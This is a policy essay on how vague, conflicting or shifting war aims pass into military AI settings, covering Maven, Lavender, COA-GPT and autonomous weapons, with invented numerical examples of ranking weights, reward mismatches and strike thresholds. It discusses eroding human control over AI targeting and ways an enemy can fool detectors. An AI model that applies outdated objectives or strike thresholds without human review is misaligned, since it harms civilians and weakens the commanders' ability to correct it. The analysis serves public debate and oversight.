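# Unclear War Aims and Military AI: Evaluation, Escalation and Control

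## How a war's aims reach an AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, draft plans and advise commanders, and some weapons use it to choose what to hit. In each role the software works from instructions, such as a category of object to look for, a score to maximise or a goal typed into a prompt. These instructions derive, through several layers of command, from the government's reason for going to war. That reason is often unclear because governments state it loosely, pursue conflicting goals or change their minds during the fighting. Analysts disagree about how much this matters for military AI, including whether tests of a system remain meaningful, whether escalation becomes more likely, and who can correct or stop the software in use. The evidence comes from past wars, the 2026 war with Iran, simulated crises and the literature on testing.

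An aim is the political result for which a government fights, such as a neighbour's withdrawal or a treaty. An objective is what a force or an AI system has to achieve in service of the aim, such as the capture of a port. (Lawyers use "military objective" to mean something the law of war allows a force to attack, but "lawful target" is less confusing.) Aims and objectives are easy to confuse because an objective can be precise even when the aim behind it is unclear. Strategic clarity is the degree to which a government states its aims, keeps them consistent and stable, and links them to the objectives it gives its forces.

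### From the aim down to the settings

In a hypothetical war, a government is fighting a coastal state whose navy threatens merchant shipping in a nearby strait. The government first orders its forces to destroy that navy. Some weeks later it wants the strait reopened, and later still it wants the enemy government to negotiate.

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, describes how the US military gets from such wishes to an actual strike. The process starts with strategic guidance from the president and the secretary of defense. The commander of the joint force turns the guidance into objectives and an end state, the set of conditions that would count as having achieved them all. The commander also provides the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result, which subordinates can fall back on when the plan no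 longer fits. A captain ordered to "destroy the navy so that merchant ships can pass" has grounds to stop chasing a frigate and deal with a minefield, which he would not have if the orders said only "destroy the navy".

Military units receive limits on the use of force along with the purpose of an operation. Rules of engagement are orders on when and how troops may use force, and troops must follow the law of war whatever their orders. Staffs also keep a no-strike list of protected people and places, and a restricted list of valid targets that a unit may attack only under stated conditions. For some sensitive targets, where a strike could have diplomatic consequences or is likely to harm civilians, the president or the secretary of defense must personally review the plan for the individual target.

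Staffs then turn objectives into tasks, and tasks into target priorities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold that a target's importance depends on what striking it would contribute to the commander's objectives. They distinguish a high-value target, which the enemy commander needs for his own mission, from a high-payoff target, whose loss would significantly help the friendly plan. In the invented war, the enemy's flagship may be high-value throughout. Sinking it would help a great deal if the order is to destroy the navy, less if the problem is mines in a shipping lane, and might do harm if the admiral aboard could order a ceasefire at sea. Staffs use these judgments to produce a prioritised list. The manual warns that without them, targeting turns into "simply servicing a list of targets".

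Militaries use software at the lowest level of command, and increasingly at every level above it. Somebody has to convert the priorities into weights for a ranking program, thresholds for an alert, written instructions for a language model, or labels on the pictures used to train a detector. The war's aim reaches the system only through these settings and labels, so a purpose that nobody put into them is missing from the system, however well the officers understand it.

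To help commanders tell whether operations are working, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for two kinds of measure at the outset, along with the objectives. A measure of performance tracks whether a force did its task, such as the number of ships struck per day or sorties flown. A measure of effectiveness tracks whether doing the task moved the situation towards the aim. When the order is to destroy the navy, the two nearly coincide, since sunk ships are most of what the commander wants. They differ more when the order is to reopen the strait. A force can sink thirty small boats a day, and a dashboard that counts strikes will show strong results, while shipowners keep their tankers in port for fear of mines. For talks, a good measure of effectiveness is hard to write because the result is a decision in the minds of a few enemy leaders, and the Joint Chiefs caution that even ordinary effects may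 take days, weeks or months to show.

### Vague, conflicting and shifting aims

People tend to run together three different complaints about war aims. They enter the chain at different places and call for different repairs.

A vague aim first causes problems at the top of the chain, where the commander has to turn it into an objective. Suppose the government in the example never said why it wanted the navy destroyed. If it wanted to protect shipping, stores of mines matter more than frigates. If it wanted to end the enemy's reach into distant waters, the frigates come first. If it hoped that the regime would fall, the navy hardly matters. Each aim produces a different ranking of targets, and the officer who sets the ranking has to pick one. The manual tells targeting staff and planners to resolve unclear objectives, which works as long as somebody above them has an answer. The problem is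 hard to see at the next link in the chain, because "Destroy the navy" looks like a sound objective, measurable and achievable, and a program built to serve it will run normally.

A war's aims can each be clear and still conflict. The conflict surfaces when staffs set priorities, because the commander ranks targets by the relative priority of the objectives they serve, and a target can help one objective while hurting another. For example, a ranking program might score a naval headquarters +8 for control of the strait and −6 for the prospect of talks, since the people inside would have to carry out any agreement. If the program weights the two objectives equally, the total is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = +1, and the headquarters goes on the target list. If a tenth of the weight moves to talks, the total is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 6 = −0.4, and the headquarters comes off. These figures are made up, but any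 program that combines several objectives into one score has such weights somewhere, and whoever sets them decides which aim comes first if the government has not.

The manual expects commanders to revise their guidance during planning and between the phases of an operation, so a change of aim is not a fault in itself. Problems arise when the change has reached only some levels of command. For example, the president announces that the goal is now talks and the commander issues new intent, but a watch officer is still working through alerts configured for the hunt for the fleet. This lag can occur at any link in the chain. It is likely to matter most in dynamic targeting, the military's term for pursuing targets that turn up during the current day's operations, because the staff has little time to return to first principles and relies on criteria set in advance.

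### Why leaders keep aims vague

It would be easy to conclude that leaders should simply be clearer. They often have good reasons not to be.

One reason to keep war aims vague is bargaining. If a government announces the least it would accept, the enemy knows what to offer, and if it announces a grand aim, settling for less is embarrassing. In the invented war, leaders who want talks may say only that they seek "a secure strait", without saying whether that means inspections, a treaty or a change of admiral. Vague aims also help coalitions, because partners who want different results can agree on the same wording. In 1990, UN Security Council Resolution 678 authorised states to use all necessary means to get Iraq out of Kuwait and also "to restore international peace and security in the area", a phrase that governments with very different hopes for Iraq could accept. The United States and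 Britain cited the same resolution to justify invading Iraq in 2003. At home, some legislators may want a short punitive campaign while others want the enemy disarmed for good, and a vague aim lets both groups keep voting to fund the war. It also lets a leader stop fighting and call the outcome a success.

Vague war aims can also do harm. An enemy who can't tell what would satisfy his attacker may assume the worst and fight on, and allies may discover too late that they had agreed to different wars. But a leader who is vague in public can still give precise orders. A president can refuse to tell reporters what terms he would accept, for example, and still tell the commander privately which enemy officials must survive to negotiate. The harder cases for military AI arise when the leader hides his purpose from his own commanders too, or has none yet. Such choices are then left to a staff officer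 or a program's default setting, though neither has the authority to make them.

### Four kinds of system

How an unclear war aim affects an AI system depends on how the system gets its objective. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military uses of AI by type and argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. The same caution applies to criticisms based on unclear aims. Four kinds of system matter here, and a useful question about each is whether a user states the objective explicitly or it is built in.

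Much of the software counts as decision support, in which a program analyses, ranks or recommends and a person formally decides. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) notes that militaries can use such tools at every step of targeting, from designating and identifying a target through tracking and vetting to approval. It also warns that the tools can weaken a person's judgment as well as support it. Older tools follow fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large sets of data. An officer can read a rule and see what it is for, but part of a learned system's objective lies in the examples it learned from and in the choice of what to measure, so nobody can find that part by reading the instructions.

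Target detection and ranking is the kind of military AI most in the news, and the US military's Maven Smart System is the best-known platform. Some settings in these systems are explicit. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir, an American software company, says users of its MetaConstellation platform can define their own rules for when an alert goes off. Other parts are built in. The Israeli system Lavender, known mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, uses phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address to give each person a risk score, and ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat. Raising or lowering the cut-off makes the list shorter or longer, but the score still doesn't measure whether killing the person would bring the war's political result closer.

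When a language model gives advice or drafts plans, the user states the objective in ordinary words, which only partly solves the problem. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental planner from a US Army research laboratory ("COA" stands for course of action). A commander or staff officer gives it the mission in a prompt of text and images, the model proposes plans within seconds, and the officer can ask for changes. A simulation then scores the approved plan by the casualties on both sides and by a total reward, which adds 10 for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain and subtracts 10 for friendly units that are lost or retreat.

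The objective stated in a prompt can conflict with the one built into the same product. In the invented war, the prompt is "reopen the strait". A plan that hunts down six missile boats and loses one friendly ship earns 60 − 10 = 50 points under COA-GPT's reward. A plan that escorts tankers, clears mines and sinks one boat without loss matches the prompt better but earns only 10 points, or 20 if the strait itself counts as key terrain. The mismatch is worse when the aim becomes talks, because pulling two ships back as a gesture to the enemy loses 20 points. COA-GPT is a research prototype, and the person who makes the final choice can reject the highest-scoring plan. Gallitelli objects that the metrics leave out the will of the enemy and of civilians, and the long-term consequences, which are roughly what a change of aim is about.

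Agentic command-and-control tools pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources, tools and subtasks. An officer might tell one to keep the strait open to tankers, and it would then pull sensor feeds, request a satellite pass, draft tasks for patrol boats and revise them overnight. The officer states only the top-level objective, and the system generates the objectives beneath it. Its training shapes how it fills in whatever the officer left out. A vague aim therefore leaves more for such a tool to fill in than for a ranking program, which does one narrow job however little information it has about the war.

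Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. In the narrowest of these weapons, the objective is almost entirely built in. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a stationary target without its operator in an emergency, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images, and some long-range anti-ship missiles can pick a particular vessel out of a group. A war aim reaches such a missile only through the decision to launch it and through the area and conditions that the operator sets beforehand. The broadest form is what Wood and colleagues call full mission autonomy, in which people give a system a broad goal and it plans and carries out its own attack. Developers are pursuing this mostly for aircraft that would fly as wingmen to human pilots. Such a weapon could misread its goal in the same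 way as an agentic staff tool, and it could then attack on the basis of that misreading.

### What should change when the aim does

The table sets out, for the invented war, which instructions to the software would need changing at each turn and which usually would not.

| Instruction | Destroy the navy | Reopen the strait | Bring the enemy to talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | Warships, submarines, naval bases | Minelayers, shore missiles and their radars | Low for most new strikes; high only where a loss adds pressure without wrecking talks |
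| Alert rules | Warship leaves port | Boat loiters in the shipping lane | Enemy units pull back, or break a local truce |
| Planner's prompt and scoring | Reduce the fleet | Restore safe passage | Keep pressure on and channels open |
| Measure of effectiveness | Share of the fleet able to sail | Merchant transits per day | Replies through mediators (a weak proxy) |
| Restricted list | Fuel depots close to towns | Add docks that merchant ships will need | Add the headquarters and phone lines of likely negotiators |
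| Recognition labels | Warship types | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| No-strike list and legal limits | In force | In force | In force |

The bottom two rows do not change with the war's aim. A frigate looks the same whatever the war is for, so a detector that recognises one needs no retraining when the aim changes. Legal protection does not depend on the aim either. Staffs update a no-strike list when facts change, for instance when a school moves into an empty building, but a new political goal does not entitle them to delete entries.

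Sometimes a new aim does require new labels. The order to reopen the strait makes mines and converted fishing boats important, and a detector trained for the hunt for the fleet may have no category for them. It would still report warships accurately but miss the mines and boats that are keeping the tankers in port. Adding those categories means gathering new images, then retraining and retesting the detector. That could take weeks or longer, whereas a staff officer can rewrite a prompt in minutes and reset ranking weights in an afternoon. A crew at sea cannot retrain the seeker in a missile that is already aboard. After a sudden change of aim, a force may therefore spend some time running a planner that works towards the new objective with output from a detector built for the old one.

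## The case for speed and scale

One answer to that lag is to make everything faster. Supporters of this view want armed forces to field AI now and improve it in use, whether or not political leaders have settled what the next war will be for. The main official text is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force.

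Hegseth treats military AI as a race that the faster side will win. He asks his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, but AI researchers use the term for how well a system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. A planning system still working towards last month's objective would be imperfectly aligned in that sense, so his claim also applies to changing war aims, which he never mentions.

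Hegseth set up seven projects that must show progress every month. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the kill chain, the steps that lead from finding a target to striking it. He wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He groups testing and certification with contracting and hiring as areas where policy slows fielding, and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wants success measured by continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. Continued funding for each system will depend largely on figures for usage and "mission impact". Usage is a measure of performance. Mission impact could be a measure of effectiveness, but Hegseth leaves the definition to the department's AI office.

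Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, uses industrial history to argue for the same approach. In an interview summarised in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), he said that the United States built 154 different airframes in the Second World War, of which maybe ten mattered, and that it should now be fielding 154 variants of its LUCAS attack drone. He implies that nobody could have picked the ten in advance.

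### How Maven works

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the main exhibit for this view. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pieced together its workings from public demonstrations, interviews and company documents in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The software first combines drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts had previously spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

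Computer-vision models, which learn from labelled pictures, then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. Blue boxes mark schools, hospitals and friendly forces. In the invented war over the strait, an officer could ask for all ships and then narrow the search to warships. People check the labels, discard anything that is not a lawful target and rank the rest by priority. When a user selects a target, another algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons to strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, analysts use the same screen to assess the damage.

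A change of aim mainly affects what people search for and which targets come first. An officer can usually reset both without rebuilding the software, which is a reason to field such a tool early.

Language models, added later, let an officer question the data in ordinary English, ask for possible courses of action and search for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude provided these functions, although the company and the Pentagon came into dispute over terms of use in 2026. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says the models raised the number of targets processed a day from about 1,000 to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026).

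### From drone footage to a permanent programme

Project Maven began in April 2017 because US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to Lawfare's account of Manson's book, the first users, special operators in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner.

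The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then turned a video tool into a targeting system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers tried each version and developers revised it. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Because this compares an exercise with a war, it is better evidence about staff workload than about results in combat.

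Meanwhile, American forces found more uses for Maven. They used it to monitor threats around Kabul airport during the 2021 evacuation, to tell Ukraine where Russian equipment was in 2022, and by early 2024 to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. During the 2026 air war with Iran, military users used 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026).

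On 9 March 2026, during that war, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the defence budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that he wanted "stable funding and resourcing" for it. His memo moved oversight to the Pentagon's AI office, gave the Army the contracts and set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. The department's budget request for the following year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

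### Where the 60% figure comes from

The best-known public figure for Maven's accuracy is about 60%, for correctly identifying tanks. It comes from Bloomberg's podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (28 February 2024), which put the figure for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps at about 84%. Experts told Bloomberg that Maven's rate could fall to 30% in snow or under cloud, or when the software was looking for a new type of object. The podcast gives no sample size or false-alarm rate.

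An older 60% figure for Maven comes from December 2017, when the team tried its algorithms on video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that after a few days the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after six updates, it had reached about 80%. The two 60% figures cover different objects and probably different software, so they don't show that Maven failed to improve over six years.

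Neither figure measures Maven's accuracy in the war with Iran, which began two years after the podcast. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon assessment of 2023–2024, but gives no new accuracy rate.

Even the low figure is compatible with the case for scale. Suppose that 1,000 tanks appear in a large set of images and analysts have time to search a tenth of it. They come across 100 tanks and identify 84 of them at a rate of 84%. Software that searches all the images finds 600 tanks at a rate of 60%, and still finds 300 at 30%. But the rate of false alarms is not given. If the software also flags several thousand lorries and sheds, the analysts may use all the time they saved ruling them out, or they may stop checking properly.

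### The argument in steps

No advocate sets out in full why a force should field AI before its government knows what it wants. Their statements do fit together, though, into an argument of roughly this form:

1. Aims always change in war, so a force that waits for settled aims will wait for ever.
2. Faster sensing and planning give leaders more choices, whatever they turn out to want.
3. Objectives at the operational level can be clear when the politics is not.
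4. People still decide what to strike.
5. Delay hands the advantage to rivals.

Maven's history is good evidence for the argument's first step. Nobody in 2017 could have written down the aims of an evacuation from Kabul or a campaign in the Red Sea. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that the shift to a much higher tempo after the Hamas attack of October 2023 went smoothly because her command had spent about twelve months on digital exercises. Historians could test the general claim that aims change by counting how often governments changed their stated aims in past wars. The argument doesn't require that aims always change, only that they change often and that a force can't build the tools after they do.

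The claim about wider choices contains the best reply to the problem of lag. American air planners work on a 72-hour cycle, so if the president switches on Monday from destroying the enemy's navy to seeking talks, staffs have already planned the next three days of sorties against the fleet. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI tools offer a chance to revisit that timeline. Sankar makes a much larger claim in Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*, where he says that one person did in two weeks the sort of planning for Iran that took 50 people six months in the 2003 war. That would cut the labour from about 1,300 person-weeks to 2, a 650-fold gain. Retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led Maven's development at the 18th Airborne Corps, has spoken of planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower,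 according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that cites The Economist. The gap between tenfold and 650-fold suggests that the two men are counting different work, and Sankar has a commercial interest because his company sells the product.

Either gain would be large, but neither figure measures whether leaders get more options to choose from. A staff that saves five months can prepare an escort plan, a blockade and a limited strike for the president to compare, or it can prepare one strike plan with many more targets. Researchers could find out which happens by having staffs plan for the same crisis with and without the tools and counting the distinct options that reach the commander.

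Advocates can cite Iran as an example of operational clarity. On 10 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen 83% and ballistic missile attacks 90% since the start of the war. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports these figures and adds that it was unclear how much longer the operation would last. Fewer missiles landing on one's own bases is a good result under almost any aim. The same is true of clearing mines in the invented war, but not of bombing the naval headquarters. Planners could test how widely the premise holds by ranking the same targets under several plausible aims and checking how much the ranking changes.

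People who argue that humans remain in control usually cite Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. In a video of 11 March 2026, he said that AI tools turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools. Approval records could confirm that a person signed off each strike, but human control also requires that the person have the time and information to refuse. Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that load equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is already eroding at the current pace. An armed force could measure that ability by recording how often officers reject a recommendation, and by planting known errors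 in exercises to see how many they catch.

The premise about rivals is the hardest to test. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, places Maven in a line of "offsets", technologies that make up for an enemy's larger numbers. Pirate Wires lists nuclear weapons as the first, stealth aircraft and precision weapons as the second, and AI and autonomy as the third. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically deployed too little AI. Intelligence agencies can estimate what rivals have fielded, but they would also need to know how long a lead lasts. Hegseth's 30-day rule is based on the assumption that models become outdated within months. If so, a short delay would set the United States back considerably, but a rival's lead from a single new model would fade just as quickly. Part of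 Hegseth's claim is a value judgment, because even with perfect forecasts somebody would have to decide how many mistaken strikes a given lead is worth.

If all five steps hold, they support fielding a system before the aims are settled. Waiving tests, which Hegseth's board may be able to do, requires a further premise, that developers learn faster from use in the field than from trials beforehand. The ScanEagle trial is evidence for this. The developers had trained the algorithm on archived video from elsewhere in the Middle East, found more scrub and fewer buildings at the real site, and corrected much of the resulting error in days. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon likewise noticed that bad weather was degrading an algorithm and got developers to improve it. Those corrections came quickly because an analyst can see at once when the algorithm has wrongly put a yellow box around a shed. But it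 may take months to find out whether destroying a real tank brought the enemy closer to talks, and by then the developers will have shipped many more updates without that information.

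## The case that AI makes clear judgment more valuable

Faster updates can't steer a system towards an aim that nobody has settled. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that better AI will make this problem more pressing. They made the case in a Brookings Institution essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), and developed it in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in the journal International Security. They don't oppose military AI, but whereas Hegseth treats slow adoption as the main danger, they expect a force with plenty of AI to run short of good data and clear purposes. Their argument has reached the US Air Force Academy, where a set of course notes, *Prediction Machines*, teaches cadets that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction becomes less expensive.

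### Prediction without a purpose

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, so it covers recognising a frigate in a photograph as well as forecasting where the frigate will be tomorrow. Judgment means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each possible result would be. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, their short version of the argument in The National Interest, explains that a program can predict rain, but only the person going out can say whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. In war, judgment covers objectives and limits on force, including the rules of engagement.

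Economists call two goods complements if people use them together, as with bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of both. Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for data and judgment to rise in the same way, since somebody has to decide whether each new prediction is worth acting on.

*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) presents the argument formally. It assumes that people have to work out their payoffs, which takes time and effort, whereas textbook models of choice assume that people already know them. A bank, for example, knows that it should approve honest card payments and refuse fraudulent ones. When it isn't sure whether a payment is honest, it also needs to know how much worse it is to pay a thief than to turn away a customer.

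A small version of the model shows how an unclear aim affects the usefulness of a good prediction. Suppose an officer in the invented war is deciding whether to bomb the naval headquarters, and the admiral is equally likely to be inside or away. In either case, the strike is worth +1 or −2 depending on what the government wants, and until the officer learns that, both values are equally likely. Not bombing the building is worth 0.

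With no further information, a strike is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the officer doesn't strike. If software tells him where the admiral is, he gains nothing, because he doesn't know whether the admiral's presence makes the strike better or worse, and the average is still −0.5. If he knows what a strike is worth with and without the admiral there, but not where the admiral is, he strikes only when it is worth +1 in both cases, which happens a quarter of the time and gains him 0.25 on average. If he also knows where the admiral is, he strikes whenever it is worth +1 in the actual case and gains 0.5 on average, so the prediction doubles the value of his judgment.

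Agrawal and colleagues add that prediction and judgment are complements only if judgment is not too difficult. An officer who can't find out what his government wants, because it hides its purpose or has none, is in the case where a perfect prediction is worth 0.

### One detector, two thresholds

Aims also affect how sure a force should be before it strikes. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 small craft as possible missile boats, and gives 400 of them a score of 0.97, 300 a score of 0.85 and 300 a score of 0.60. The scores are calibrated, which means that about 85% of the craft scored 0.85 are missile boats.

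Suppose a strike on a missile boat has value B and a mistaken strike, such as one on a fishing boat, does harm C. If the probability that a craft is a missile boat is p, the expected value of striking it is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive only if p is greater than C / (B + C).

While the government aims to destroy the enemy's navy, it sets B, the value of a correct strike, at 1 and C, the harm from a wrong strike, at 4. Later it wants talks, which a neighbouring state has offered to host. That state's fishermen work in the same waters, so C rises to 19. For simplicity, B stays at 1.

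| | Destroy the navy (C = 4) | Bring the enemy to talks (C = 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 4/5 = 0.80 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Craft struck | 700 | 400 |
| Expected errors | 12 + 45 = 57 | 12 |
| Expected correct strikes | 643 | 388 |
| Net value | 643 − 57 × 4 = 415 | 388 − 12 × 19 = 160 |

The aim has changed, but the detector is the same. If nobody resets the threshold, the force still strikes 700 craft, which under the new aim are worth 643 − 57 × 19 = −440 points. That is 600 points less than the right threshold would give. The loss grows with the number of predictions. With five times as many candidates in the same proportions, about the increase that Manson reported for Maven, the same oversight would lose 3,000 points.

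These numbers are invented, but the amount of error that is acceptable does vary between real missions. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, writes that commanders accept some error as part of fighting but may tolerate much less in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. He considers that difference a matter of judgment too.

The formula leaves out some things a commander must weigh. It gives every error the same weight, although the first fishing boat sunk could end the talks by itself. It also assumes that hitting the right boat is good. Once the government wants talks, sinking a correctly identified missile boat may do harm, in which case B is negative and no score is high enough to justify a strike. A more accurate detector would then make the force more reliable at hitting boats it should leave alone. A commander also cannot escape his legal duties by entering a low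 value for C.

*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) objects to turning context-dependent assessments into numerical thresholds at all, arguing that this can narrow commanders' judgment and push them towards the machine's choice. The worry is fair in this example. An officer who comes on shift and finds "0.80" on a settings screen sees nothing about fishermen or a navy, and may take the number for a technical property of the detector. But the trade-off remains even if nobody writes down a number. An officer who decides by eye which boats look suspicious enough is also applying a threshold, and his superiors will find it harder to inspect.

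### Where machines do well

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI's usefulness to vary with the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment. Their table, slightly reworded, gives an example of each combination.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-defined judgment** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work as a team: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

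Their commercial example for the top left is the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks follow well-mapped routes and rarely need human help, according to Georgia Tech's account of their research. At the top right, a weapon is given a specific goal but unreliable data, and may fire on civilians or friendly troops. At the bottom left, analysts have more reports than they can read, and software can sort them if people work hard to guide and check it. At the bottom right, a government has to decide what it is fighting for when its information is poor and its officials disagree.

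A task can move to a different cell when the aim changes, even if the software stays the same. Ranking the enemy's ships is well defined when the order is to destroy the navy. It becomes difficult when the government wants talks, because the staff must then decide which losses would make the enemy negotiate and which would make it abandon the talks. A new aim can also make data scarce, as it does for the detector trained on many frigates but few converted fishing boats. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue more generally that existing data may become irrelevant when mission objectives change, and that a person is needed to notice this.

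In his 2023 article, Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that favour machine learning, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. One is clear feedback on well-defined goals. War colleges teach officers to seek this, but Lindsay finds that goals in practice are "ambiguous, contested, and evolving", and that military organisations fall back on measuring their own performance. A program that learns from such measures will get better at striking boats whether or not tankers are sailing. Another condition is that what the machine learns should not change quickly, which is harder to meet if AI speeds up war, as its supporters hope.

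Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that militaries will need more judgment from more people, including junior ones. They borrow General Charles Krulak's phrase "the strategic corporal" for a low-ranking soldier whose local decisions have political consequences. Such a soldier would have to read the machine's predictions, doubt the data behind them and understand why the force is fighting. They also warn that responsibility could spread so widely that nobody holds it, and that junior soldiers could be drawn into politics and politicians into tactical decisions.

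The Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which a small cell matched a very large one, seem to be serious evidence against the view that AI will leave headquarters as large as before. But the exercises measured how quickly staff could find and process targets, which is mostly prediction. They did not measure how many people a force needs to decide whether those targets are still the right ones, or to maintain the software and its data.

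### Enemies who change the problem

The enemy can respond to AI too. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The adversary can adopt tactics absent from the training data, pursue unexpected aims, or corrupt the data. Lindsay notes that the computer scientist David Parnas made an early form of this argument when he objected to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s. Parnas wrote that fire-control software depends on assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can make some of those assumptions false on the day of battle.

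In the threshold example, the enemy might build fishing boats that look like missile boats, so that only 80% of the craft the detector scores at 0.97 are real targets. The 400 strikes would then include 80 errors, and at C = 19 their net value would be 320 − 1,520 = −1,200. The enemy could also undermine the judgment behind the threshold, for example by putting civilians aboard his missile boats. The attacker's generals, ministers and allies would then have to argue about what a strike costs. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to target alliances and public support because clear and agreed judgment has become a source of military strength. Leaders therefore have another reason to be precise with their commanders but guarded in public.

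For these reasons they expect wars with a lot of AI to drag on with ambiguous results, while many others predict fast and decisive ones. Lindsay later added that fighting reveals how much each side is willing to suffer, but a force that fights with robots reveals little about this. Its enemy may try to find out by attacking civilians, spreading the fighting to places without robots or prolonging the war. Lindsay sees some evidence of this in American drone campaigns.

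The evidence from Ukraine is weaker. In the National Interest article, from the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion, Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that AI was prolonging the war by helping Ukraine to resist. Their examples were mostly indirect, such as Western intelligence analysis and Microsoft's defence against malware, and they also attributed the war's length to Russia's failure to plan for determined resistance. That failure could have led to a long war even without AI. The prediction also doesn't specify how long a war would last, so a single war could hardly refute it.

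### Can someone settle the payoffs in advance?

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can sometimes specify judgment beforehand. If a commander can state exactly when a machine should act, one decision covers thousands of cases, and power moves towards the top of the organisation. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead to a standard treatment, while diabetes or depression requires a new decision for each patient. The threshold of 0.95 works like the standard treatment, because once someone has thought hard about C, the software can apply the answer to every boat.

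This concession supports the argument for speed and scale. A warship's crew can decide in peacetime to stop incoming missiles, and almost no change in war aims would alter that decision. Agrawal and colleagues find that, in complex settings, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether the prediction allows decisions to be automated. So better prediction need not lead more people to exercise judgment. A few officials might decide how much each outcome matters for a whole force, and their choices would matter more because machines would apply them so often.

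The arrangement works only while the payoffs stay the same. When the aim changes, somebody has to notice that the rule is out of date, and a force that has removed people from the decision has fewer chances to notice. The Air Force Academy's notes point out that judgment takes time and that slow decisions are especially harmful in combat, so there will always be pressure to make more judgments in advance than is wise.

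### When the machine advises on judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay developed their argument before people could ask chatbots for advice on war aims. The 2018 model is based on the assumption that only humans can work out payoffs. Language models now offer advice on payoffs too. An officer can ask one how bad it would be to sink a neutral fishing boat during negotiations and get a reasoned answer in seconds. Researchers have used simulations to study the separate question of whether such advice is safe in a crisis.

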